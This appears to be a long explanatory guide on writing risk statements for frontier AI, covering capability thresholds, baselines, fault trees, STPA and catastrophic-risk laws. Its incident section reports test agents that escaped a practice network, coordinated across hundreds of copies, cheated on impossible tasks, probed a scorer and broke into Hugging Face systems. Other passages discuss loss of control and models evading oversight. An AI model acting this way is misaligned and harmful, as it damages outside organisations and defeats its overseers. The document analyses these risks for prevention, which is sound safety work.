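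So one remedy is to state the test result itself. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, shows how to define such a result, though METR does not put the framework forward as its own recommendation. The draft describes a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. Its measurable test for this capability is whether the model solves, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

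The test result is hard to dispute, but the test doesn't measure cost or damage, both of which the description mentions. A model could pass while costing ten times as much as the expert, or pass on puzzles unlike any hospital's network. The author therefore still has to explain why the result matters for the event in the statement.

This becomes harder as the measurement gets further from the harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared limits on AI capability based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may be useful for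 tracking general progress, but a risk owner can't learn anything about the risk to hospitals from "because the model's perplexity is 4.1" (an invented value).

Another remedy is to state the capability as an assumption, with a level of confidence. OpenAI did roughly this in 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August) announced that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" that level. *Path to Astra* (1 September) announced that, after further tests, OpenAI now believed Astra did meet it.

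The company's confidence rose over those weeks, but none of these phrases shows by how much. "We cannot rule it out" could mean 5% or 60%. The phrase does have the advantage of being true of the evidence the company has today, and the author can make it more useful by adding a number and explaining what it is based on.

The number also affects the likelihood of the event. If C means that the agent has the capability and E means that it breaks into a hospital,

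P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff are 70% confident that the agent has the capability, and put the chance of a break-in at 2% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4%. One manager could defend 2% as the likelihood of a break-in and another could defend 1.4%, so the entry should make clear whether its figure assumes the agent has the capability. It is better to record the 70% and the 2% separately, because a new test may settle whether the agent has the capability without changing the 2%.

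The remaining remedy is a conditional entry, which becomes active when a model crosses a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a similar "if-then" structure in company frameworks. The main advantage of this structure is that a company can prepare for dangers that don't exist yet without paying for every safeguard now or starting too late. A company can still follow Leitner's rule against conditions inside a risk statement by writing an ordinary statement and putting the condition in a separate status field, for example "inactive until a model solves half of the eight-hour challenges".

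However, if the test that activates a conditional entry understates the model's ability, the entry stays inactive when it should already have an owner and a plan. A company can reduce this danger by setting the trigger below the level of ability it fears and by testing often. METR's draft includes lighter tests at every doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools.

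For an existing model, the test result is usually the best cause to state, with an assumption beside it wherever the test differs from the real situation. Conditional entries are better for models the company has not built yet. They work poorly for ambiguous results, because the risk would have no active entry while staff argued about whether the model had met the condition.

### Why a capability threshold is not a whole risk

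Most developers already have thresholds that could activate such entries. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. This table breaks down four of these thresholds, all concerning chemical and biological weapons or the wider CBRN group (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

| Threshold | Cause | Event | Consequence |
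|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model can give novices meaningful help. | Named only as what the help is for: creating known threats | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of one without human help when connected to equipment. | Named only as something the model makes possible | None |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources. | Left to separate "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
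| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background. | Named only as what the help is for: obtaining and deploying weapons | None |

These are the versions METR quoted in December 2025. Anthropic has since moved to thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

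All four thresholds state a cause, but none describes an attack that may happen, since a model could meet any of them without anyone attempting one. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to a full risk statement because it includes harm. But "expected harm" combines likelihood and severity in one quantity, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for the same reason.

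The companies do consider events and consequences when they set these levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first develops a threat model for each area, and its general definitions of the levels refer to harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm along them.

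If the analysis of the paths is right, a model below this capability threshold can't cause severe harm by those paths. Reaching the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because someone must also try to cause the harm and the safeguards must fail. The threshold doesn't protect against a path the analysts missed, which might require less ability.

Some thresholds assume access as well as ability. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment", and its description of Astra's cyber capability begins "with the right tools and access". This is sensible for a threshold, since a user may supply the tools later, but anyone writing a risk statement has to find out whether the model has them now.

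To turn a threshold into a risk statement, the writer adds the missing parts. The threshold for OpenAI's High level, for example, supplies only the first clause of a statement such as "Because the model can give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and users can get around its refusals, a small group may release a pathogen, which would kill thousands of people."

The Frontier Model Forum calls thresholds like these "enabling capability thresholds". They mark abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without more safeguards. The Forum distinguishes them from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which developers use to decide whether a model with such an ability is safe enough to release or train further. That decision depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are expected to work and how well society could cope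 with an attack.

An acceptable-deployment threshold is therefore closer to a risk threshold, because it concerns the danger that remains. But it may not set a definite limit. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two people could agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether its safeguards meet that standard.

The word "training" also matters for the hacking test, because the agent could do harm before any release. OpenAI's High level requires full safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Its Critical level requires safeguards during development too, even if the company does not plan to release the model. If a developer links all its risk statements to release, none of them would cover the test on the practice network.

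### Compared with what?

The table leaves out a condition of OpenAI's High level, which is that the model's help must be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its model's effect with a baseline without generative AI. Such comparisons are made because a model's answer adds little to the risk if a novice could do just as much with a search engine.

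Developers disagree about what the comparison should include. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and looks for "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft also compares its models with what is currently available, including models that anyone can download. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic instead used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before accounting for safeguards.

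A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with the tools of 2023, and each of the next ten models adds one percentage point. A company that objects only to increases of more than two points will never object if it compares each model with the one before, even though the chance reaches 11%. If it compares each model with the 2023 tools instead, it will object to the third. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

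"Uniquely enable" can also exclude a risk that more than one model creates. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model would make a previously impossible attack possible, neither uniquely enables the attack, because the attacker could use the other. Both companies could then leave the risk out of their registers, even though it would not exist if neither had released its model.

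There is a reasonable case for the moving baseline too. The Forum notes that a company with a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, and may be unable to keep to it without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If an equally capable model is free to download, one company's restraint may protect very few people.

These are good reasons to consider competitors when deciding what to do, but they don't change what the model can do. A risk statement should use a fixed, dated baseline and leave the comparison with competitors to the decision that follows. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this in their 2025 policies. They measured certain capabilities against fixed dates, but allowed themselves to reconsider safeguards if a competitor went ahead with weaker ones, and promised to remain more cautious than that competitor. A fixed baseline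 still doesn't show how much risk all the companies are creating together, which Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem.

The baseline hardly matters for the hacking test. The relevant comparison is with cancelling the test, in which case this agent would not attack anyone. Criminals may attack the same hospital anyway, but that doesn't excuse the developer or make the agent's break-in less harmful.

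### The cause in the hacking test, rewritten

The earlier statement covered access and a tendency, but gave no evidence that the agent could break into a hospital. It also didn't explain why a break-in might go unnoticed. A fuller version, again with invented facts and numbers, might read:

> Version 3 of the agent broke into 11 of 20 copies of hospital systems in May and left the practice network unprompted in 2 of 40 runs. The practice network has an open route to the internet, and nobody watches the agent's traffic at night. The agent may therefore break into a hospital's computers unnoticed during the two-week test, which would kill patients by delaying their treatment.

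The description of the cause is now long, but staff can check every part of it. The risk owner can close the route and arrange for someone to watch the traffic at night. The two test results are harder to change within two weeks, but they explain why the open route is more dangerous with this agent than with most software.

The statement leaves out the hospitals' defences because the developer has not examined them. The notes should cover them with an assumption: "Real hospital systems are no harder to enter than our copies. Confidence: 60%." The notes should also include an instruction for staff to review the entry before they install version 4 or give the agent new tools.

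If engineers close the route, the author should rewrite the cause and ask for a new likelihood estimate, but keep the entry. The agent would still be able to break into hospital systems and would still have an occasional tendency to leave the network, and it might find a way out that the engineers had missed.

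## Stating the uncertain event: where in the chain to place it

In the current draft of the hacking-test statement, the event is that the agent breaks into a hospital's computers unnoticed. For that to happen, the agent has to try to leave the practice network, find a way out, come across a hospital and get past its defences. For anyone to die, the hospital then has to lose the use of something it needs, its backups have to fail, and somebody has to need urgent treatment in the meantime. Each of these steps is uncertain, so an author could use any of them as the event.

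*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines a "scenario" as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. The hazard is the source of the risk, which is the cause in a risk statement. A scenario includes the conditions that must already hold, human actions as well as technical failures, and the points at which a safeguard might work or fail. That is too much for one sentence, but an author should still write the chain out first, because it is hard to choose one step as the event without seeing the others.

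### Drawing the chain

In a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted result, the "top event", and work backwards to its causes. They join causes with AND where the result requires all of them, and with OR where one is enough. Suppose the agent can get into a hospital unnoticed only if it tries to leave, finds a way out, can beat the hospital's defences, and isn't stopped. The way out is either the open route or an unknown flaw in the server that installs software. The agent might go unstopped either because the night shift is empty or because a monitoring tool doesn't recognise the traffic.

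This gives 2 × 2 = 4 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Closing the open route eliminates two. Filling the night shift as well leaves one, in which the agent finds the unknown flaw and the tool misses the traffic.

An event tree runs forwards from something that has gone wrong, usually with a yes-or-no question at each safeguard. If the agent is already inside the hospital's systems, the first question might be whether the hospital notices within an hour. If it doesn't, the next is whether its backups work, and if they don't, the last is whether the nurses can work from paper. In this simple tree, only three "no" answers lead to deaths. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine event trees and fault trees, using an event tree for the sequence and fault trees for the chance that each safety system in it fails.

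A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event. This one, for the hacking test, is an illustration:

| Causes | Barriers before the event | Central event | Barriers after the event | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled agent that sometimes leaves the network; an open route | Closing the route; watching the traffic | An agent gains access to a hospital's computers | Stopping the agent; warning the hospital; backups; paper records | Delayed treatment; deaths |

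The diagram has the same three parts as a risk statement, so advice on choosing its centre, the top event, also applies to the event slot. Most of that advice comes from aviation. *Using our bowtie risk analysis*, from Australia's civil aviation regulator (CASA), describes the top event as the moment when people lose control over the hazard. *Creating BowTies*, from Britain's regulator (CAA), adds that it should be undesirable but recoverable. In one example from the British government page *Bow tie methodology description of examples*, the hazard is two or more aircraft flying near each other, and the top event is that they lose safe separation. This is undesirable, but the pilots can still turn away to avoid a collision.

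DASA, the Australian military's aviation regulator, warns in its *Bow Tie Methodology* against using the outcome as the top event. An engine failure is suitable because it isn't yet an accident. DASA also warns against covering several top events with one vague phrase, and recommends a separate diagram for each. But ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, concedes that there is no agreed formal definition of a good top event. An analyst can choose any event, and the quality of the analysis depends on the analyst's expertise.

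Touzet and colleagues give an AI example with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" in the centre. By the Australian standard this is too vague, like "loss of control" on its own. It also conflicts with one of the barriers on the right-hand side, "human-in-the-loop oversight", meaning that a person checks or approves what the system does. If people have already lost effective control, that oversight has presumably failed, so it can't limit the damage.

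The hacking-test statement has a milder version of this problem. Its event includes the word "unnoticed", so the developer's monitoring has already failed by the time the event occurs. But monitoring could also help after a break-in, by letting staff stop the agent and warn the hospital.

### Early, middle or late

Somebody should be able to observe the event when it happens, the developer should still be able to do something about the harm at that point, and it should make sense to assign the event a likelihood. The table applies these criteria to three possible events in the hacking test.

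| Event | Can somebody observe it? | Can the developer still act? | Does a likelihood make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: an agent connects to a machine outside the practice network | Yes, in the network logs | Yes, by stopping the run | Yes, from counts of earlier runs |
| Middle: an agent gains access to a hospital's computers | Yes, if the developer or the hospital is watching | Yes, by stopping the agent and warning the hospital | Partly, from attacks on copies of hospital systems |
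| Late: a patient dies because of delayed treatment | The hospital sees the death but may not know the cause | Not for that patient | Hardly, because no comparable cases exist |

The early event does best in the table, but it has two drawbacks that the tests don't show. The agent left the network in 2 of 40 runs, or 5%. If the two-week test consists of 100 independent runs, the chance that the agent leaves at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A manager can learn almost nothing about how worried to be from an event this close to certain, so it works better as part of the cause. Most exits also don't lead to harm, so anyone rating their severity has to imagine the rest of the chain.

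The late event also fails because it is the harm itself, which leaves the risk statement without a separate event, as in Hillson's staffing example.

For the hacking test, the middle event is the best choice. In general, the uncertain event should be the latest one after which the developer can still prevent most of the harm. Earlier steps can go into the cause or serve as warning signs, and later ones belong in the consequence.

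Where to place the uncertain event in the chain depends on who can act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six catastrophic risks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon's agent, such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. These three stages are clearly separate, but once someone has released a pathogen, health authorities can do far more than the developer.

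For a model that people use through the developer's own service, an earlier event is more useful, such as "a group planning an attack may get the help it lacks from the model". The developer can then close the account and call the police, if it recognises what the group is doing. If anyone can download the model, the developer may be unable to see or stop anything after release, so it has to make the important decision beforehand. Chin's later event is better in that case because it makes the stakes clearer.

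### When no single event stands out

Some paths to catastrophe have no obvious central event. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, object that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They describe a company that uses AI agents to write its software. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to the rules on what agents may do, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the number of human reviewers stays the same while the agents produce more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken every safeguard, and the company loses control gradually rather than on any particular day.

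An author can still write a statement about this by setting a limit, as with the pipe tests that may take more than 20 days. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. A timed drill could test whether people can still do this. With invented figures, the event could be "by December, engineers may be unable to reverse a day's worth of agents' changes within four hours".

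The notes should again record what the limit hides, which here is the trend. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

A drill will not detect gradual change outside the company. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish a sudden takeover from threats and weaknesses that may accumulate over years. Some researchers they cite worry that humanity will slowly lose power as it comes to depend on AI. A developer can write a statement about its own contribution to this, but it is unlikely to find a single event that marks the loss.

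Deliberate misuse causes a different problem, because the attacker responds to the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. Attackers learn from their failures, so an analyst who treats a hundred attempts as independent trials with the same chance of success underestimates the chance that they eventually get through.

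An author can allow for this by describing the result of a whole campaign rather than a single attempt, for example "a determined group may get past the refusals within a year". It also helps to leave the method out of the event, which should be the outcome that the different methods share. If the event is "an attacker may disguise a request as fiction" and engineers block that trick, the attacker will try another, and the register will show a falling risk although the danger may have barely changed.

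When several agents are involved, each may do only a small part of the damage, and Chin notes that nobody may be able to trace the cause of the harm to a single agent. Suppose one agent finds a password, another works out which hospital it belongs to, and a third logs in. "The agent may break into a hospital" describes only what the third agent does, and an assessor who tests agents one at a time may miss the danger. "One or more agents may gain access" covers the joint result. The likelihood of that result is still hard to estimate, because the agents may achieve more together than their separate test results suggest. Barrett and colleagues leave interactions between agents out of their analysis.

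### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the people and programs that are supposed to keep a system safe. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, calls it a relatively new technique based on an extended model of how accidents happen. The model covers more than component failure because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), losses from interactions among such parts are growing in number and importance.

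The analyst works in four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions.
2. Map the control structure, which shows who controls what, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The person or program in control might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
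4. Look for the reasons why each unsafe action might occur.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. One command in the analysis is the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The team might fail to give the order, give it when the agent has done nothing wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary. For a hospital under attack, switching the agent back on too soon is more dangerous than keeping it off too long.

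Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. His demonstration examines only four unsafe actions in detail, so it is better evidence that STPA can find such causes than of how often it does. He also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but an AI agent that looks for ways around its controls is harder to analyze than an unreliable service.

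Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary but typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They highlight an unsafe action in which the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. They explain that this could happen even with a working off switch, either because the team sees the problem but has to wait for approval or because the warning sits in a queue before it reaches them.

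They also found that the public documents name someone with authority to expand the use of a model but nobody with authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person and not say so. The researchers say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and that other analysts would plausibly reach different results from the same sources. They don't rank the hazards, because likelihoods based on public documents alone would give a false impression of precision.

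An unsafe action fits easily into the event slot of a risk statement, as in "Because night-time alerts go to an unread inbox, the on-call engineer may stop the agent too late, which would let it enter a hospital's computers." Staff can test this with a drill and fix it the next day. But the statement describes a failure to respond to danger, so it needs another entry beside it that describes the danger. STPA is most useful for finding such companion entries and causes that belong in the main one.

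### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test much like the invented one. The main accounts, all from 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They mainly studied the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's account of what happened before it. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

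OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate the models from the internet, but it let them install software from an internal server that had internet access. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through that server. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

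The causes were of four kinds:

- **Capability.** The models could find and combine previously unknown software flaws.
- **Tendency.** They often kept going when a task seemed impossible, and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.
- **Access.** The agents shared a server that had its own connection to the internet.
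- **Weak safeguards.** OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full ability, and its monitoring of their written reasoning did not cover these tests.

The event was that agents gained unauthorized access to the production systems that run Hugging Face's service. As a consequence, they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The harm was far below any catastrophic level, but the incident shows how a much worse one could begin.

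The incident also shows that a company may not notice an event it is responsible for. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security tools flagged suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

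What event could OpenAI have written down beforehand that would have covered this? The wordings below are all invented.

| Event written in early May | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|
| A criminal may use a model to attack a company. | No. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. |
| An agent may reach the internet from the test environment. | Only the first step, which had already happened by 26 May. |
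| An agent may break into a website to steal the test answers. | Arguably. It depends on why the agents did it. |
| Agents may cause a disaster at another company. | No. The harm was too small. |
| One or more agents under test may gain access to an outside computer system without permission. | Yes. |

The third wording depends on the agents' motive, which the investigators describe differently. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, since the agents had already reconstructed the answers. A break-in does the same damage either way, so the motive is better placed in the part of the risk statement that describes the cause.

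The last wording would also have covered an earlier break-in on 9 July, when an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. It might also have covered activity in May, when agents doing unrelated work used passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity led to the July attack, but a developer whose register listed the event in those words would have had a reason to treat that activity as an instance of it, more than six weeks before the main break-in.

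A good event is easy to write after the fact, but this wording needs no inside knowledge because it only concerns what a skilled agent could do with an unintended internet connection. An objection that is harder to answer is that OpenAI's staff had enough information to act without a better-worded event. Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after another alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

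STPA describes this part of the incident better than a bow-tie does, because the same command to stop was first missing, then ended too soon, then given too late. On 27 June, nobody gave the order. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software server, OpenAI took it offline and began fixing the flaws it had found, but tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI did not contain the agents until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

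The agents' return on 8 July also shows why an uncertain event should not specify a route. OpenAI had blocked the known flaws, but the agents found another within about a day. They adapted much as a human attacker would, although no human attacker was involved.

The register should list the event alongside warning signs from earlier in the chain, each tied to an action. OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

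### The event in the hacking test, rewritten

With the same invented facts as before, the statement becomes:

> Version 3 of the agent broke into 11 of 20 copies of hospital systems in May and left the practice network unprompted in 2 of 40 runs. The practice network has an open route to the internet, and nobody watches the agents' traffic at night. One or more agents may therefore gain access to a hospital's computers without permission during the two-week test, which would kill patients by delaying treatment.

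"The agent" has become "one or more agents", in case several copies share the work. "Gain access without permission" replaces "break into", because an agent that logs in with a password it found online may not seem to have broken anything. The notes should settle such borderline cases in advance and add a warning sign (also invented):

- **The event has happened if** an agent reads, changes or runs anything on a hospital's system that is closed to the public, even if it does no damage.
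- **Warning sign:** any connection from the practice network to an outside machine that is not on the approved list.
- **Response:** the on-call engineer stops all the agents within ten minutes, and only the risk owner can restart them.

Removing the word "unnoticed" changes both likelihoods beside the entry, so the old estimates are now wrong. The event is more likely, because it now includes break-ins that staff discover at once. Deaths are less likely once it has happened, because in some of those cases the engineer will stop the agents before the hospital loses anything it needs.

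## Stating the consequence: where catastrophic harm begins

The hacking-test statement still ends with "kill patients by delaying treatment", which could mean one death or a thousand. The number matters because developers reserve their strictest rules for catastrophes, and because several American states now impose duties on developers specifically for catastrophic risks. Lawmakers and companies have set very different thresholds for catastrophe and disagree about which kinds of harm count.

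### California's definition, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains the definition of "catastrophic risk" that other American states have copied. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition contains a cause, an event and a consequence, and each has limits that are easy to miss.

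The cause is the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Development and use include internal work, so a developer can't omit the hacking test on the grounds that it hasn't released the agent. The activity only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a much weaker requirement than being its sole cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, shortens this to "could cause". Someone who writes a risk statement from the summary might consider only disasters in which the model is the main cause.

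The event is something the model does. The law lists three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

For weapons, the definition covers a model that just helps, but for cyberattacks the model must act largely by itself. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack may fall outside the definition however many patients die. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an earlier draft that would have included this attack, because it covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".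 The committee's second analysis, from that September, explains that legislators had since narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they merged a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the entries now describe what a model does rather than what it could do.

The consequence is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The clause counts the dead and the injured together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would apparently meet the threshold, though 50 deaths with no injuries would not. The committee's synopsis mentions only "more than 50 deaths", so someone who read only that would wrongly exclude a chemical release that blinded 60 people and killed nobody. The law does not define "serious injury".

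Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. This makes sense for the developer's own shares, which could lose a billion dollars after an embarrassing but harmless incident. But the exclusion also covers everyone else's shares, so an agent that caused a market crash by interfering with trading systems could wipe out far more than a billion dollars of pension savings without reaching the limit.

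All the harm has to arise from "a single incident". The July draft had a broader phrase, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but a higher limit of more than 100 people. Legislators left "incident" undefined. Suppose an agent gets into 12 hospitals in one night through a supplier they share, and five patients at each hospital die. The 60 deaths exceed the limit if the attack counts as one incident, but not if each hospital counts as a separate incident. The clause does not limit how long the harm may take, so one release of a pathogen would count even if the epidemic lasted two years.

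The law addresses likelihood only by requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It gives no number for either word, so two developers could estimate the same probability and disagree about whether they have a catastrophic risk to report.

Finally, the law excludes three kinds of risk: risk from lawful activity of the federal government; harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it; and risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The last exclusion sets a fairly good baseline, because it compares the model with textbooks and websites but not with competing models. A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too.

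### Five definitions compared

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same limits, exclusions and three kinds of conduct as California's law. An amendment replaced the act's original term with "catastrophic risk" and specified harm from a single incident (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical" to the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers estimate that the three states represent about 40% of the American AI market (Capitol News Illinois), so most large developers will probably have to use this definition.

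The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

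| Definition | People | Money | One incident? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Many small harms that add up; cyberattacks that people direct; political harm; falls in share prices |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Virtually the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | Virtually the same | Presumably | Presumably the same |
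| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | No | Risks that less capable models pose equally; harm with little effect on the EU market |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in the definition | Disasters that kill hundreds; political harm |

A disaster that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold for catastrophic harm but still below OpenAI's. Readers therefore learn very little from the word "catastrophic" unless the author names the definition or, better still, gives a number. A developer can keep a higher threshold for its own purposes, but it also needs California's in its register to know which entries the law covers.

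The American definitions are weakest on slow and cumulative harm. A model could give hospitals slightly wrong advice about drug doses and cause one extra death a week somewhere in the country. After two years, 104 people would have died, but no single incident would have killed more than one of them, and giving bad medical advice is not on the list of conduct. OpenAI's definition could in principle include a slow harm, but its framework tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual loss of control, as in the software company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, is also hard to capture, because there may be no incident to count until long after people have lost the ability to intervene.

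A reasonable argument for the single-incident clause is that developers need to know when a legal duty applies, and it is much easier to establish what happened in one explosion than to work out how many of a country's deaths last year were due to a model's advice. The EU's definition covers slow harm but sets no numerical threshold. A legislature may have to accept one of these problems, but a company writing its own register can avoid both. It can record the dosing risk with a period and a population, as in "more than 50 additional deaths within 12 months across all hospitals that use the model", and note beside the entry that it probably falls outside SB 53.

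Political harm is harder to put into numbers. If a model helped a small group take over a government without killing anyone or destroying property, none of the four definitions with numerical limits would clearly cover the takeover. An author can still name the loss directly, for example "voters could not remove the government at the next election". This wording is better than "harm to democracy" because people could later agree on whether it had happened.

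### Meta's outcomes and the paths to them

Meta's first framework (Meta, 2025) starts from the disasters the company wants to prevent and works backwards, whereas most safety frameworks start from what a model can do. It names six "catastrophic outcomes", three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write one or more "threat scenarios", paths that might be enough to produce it. They then list the abilities a model would need to contribute to each scenario and design tests for those abilities.

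Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first framework in April 2026, keeps this method and adds two outcomes for loss of control. The table gives one example from each area.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | What Meta tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or easier cyberattacks that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | An AI system contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation with typical defences. | Carrying out a break-in from start to finish |
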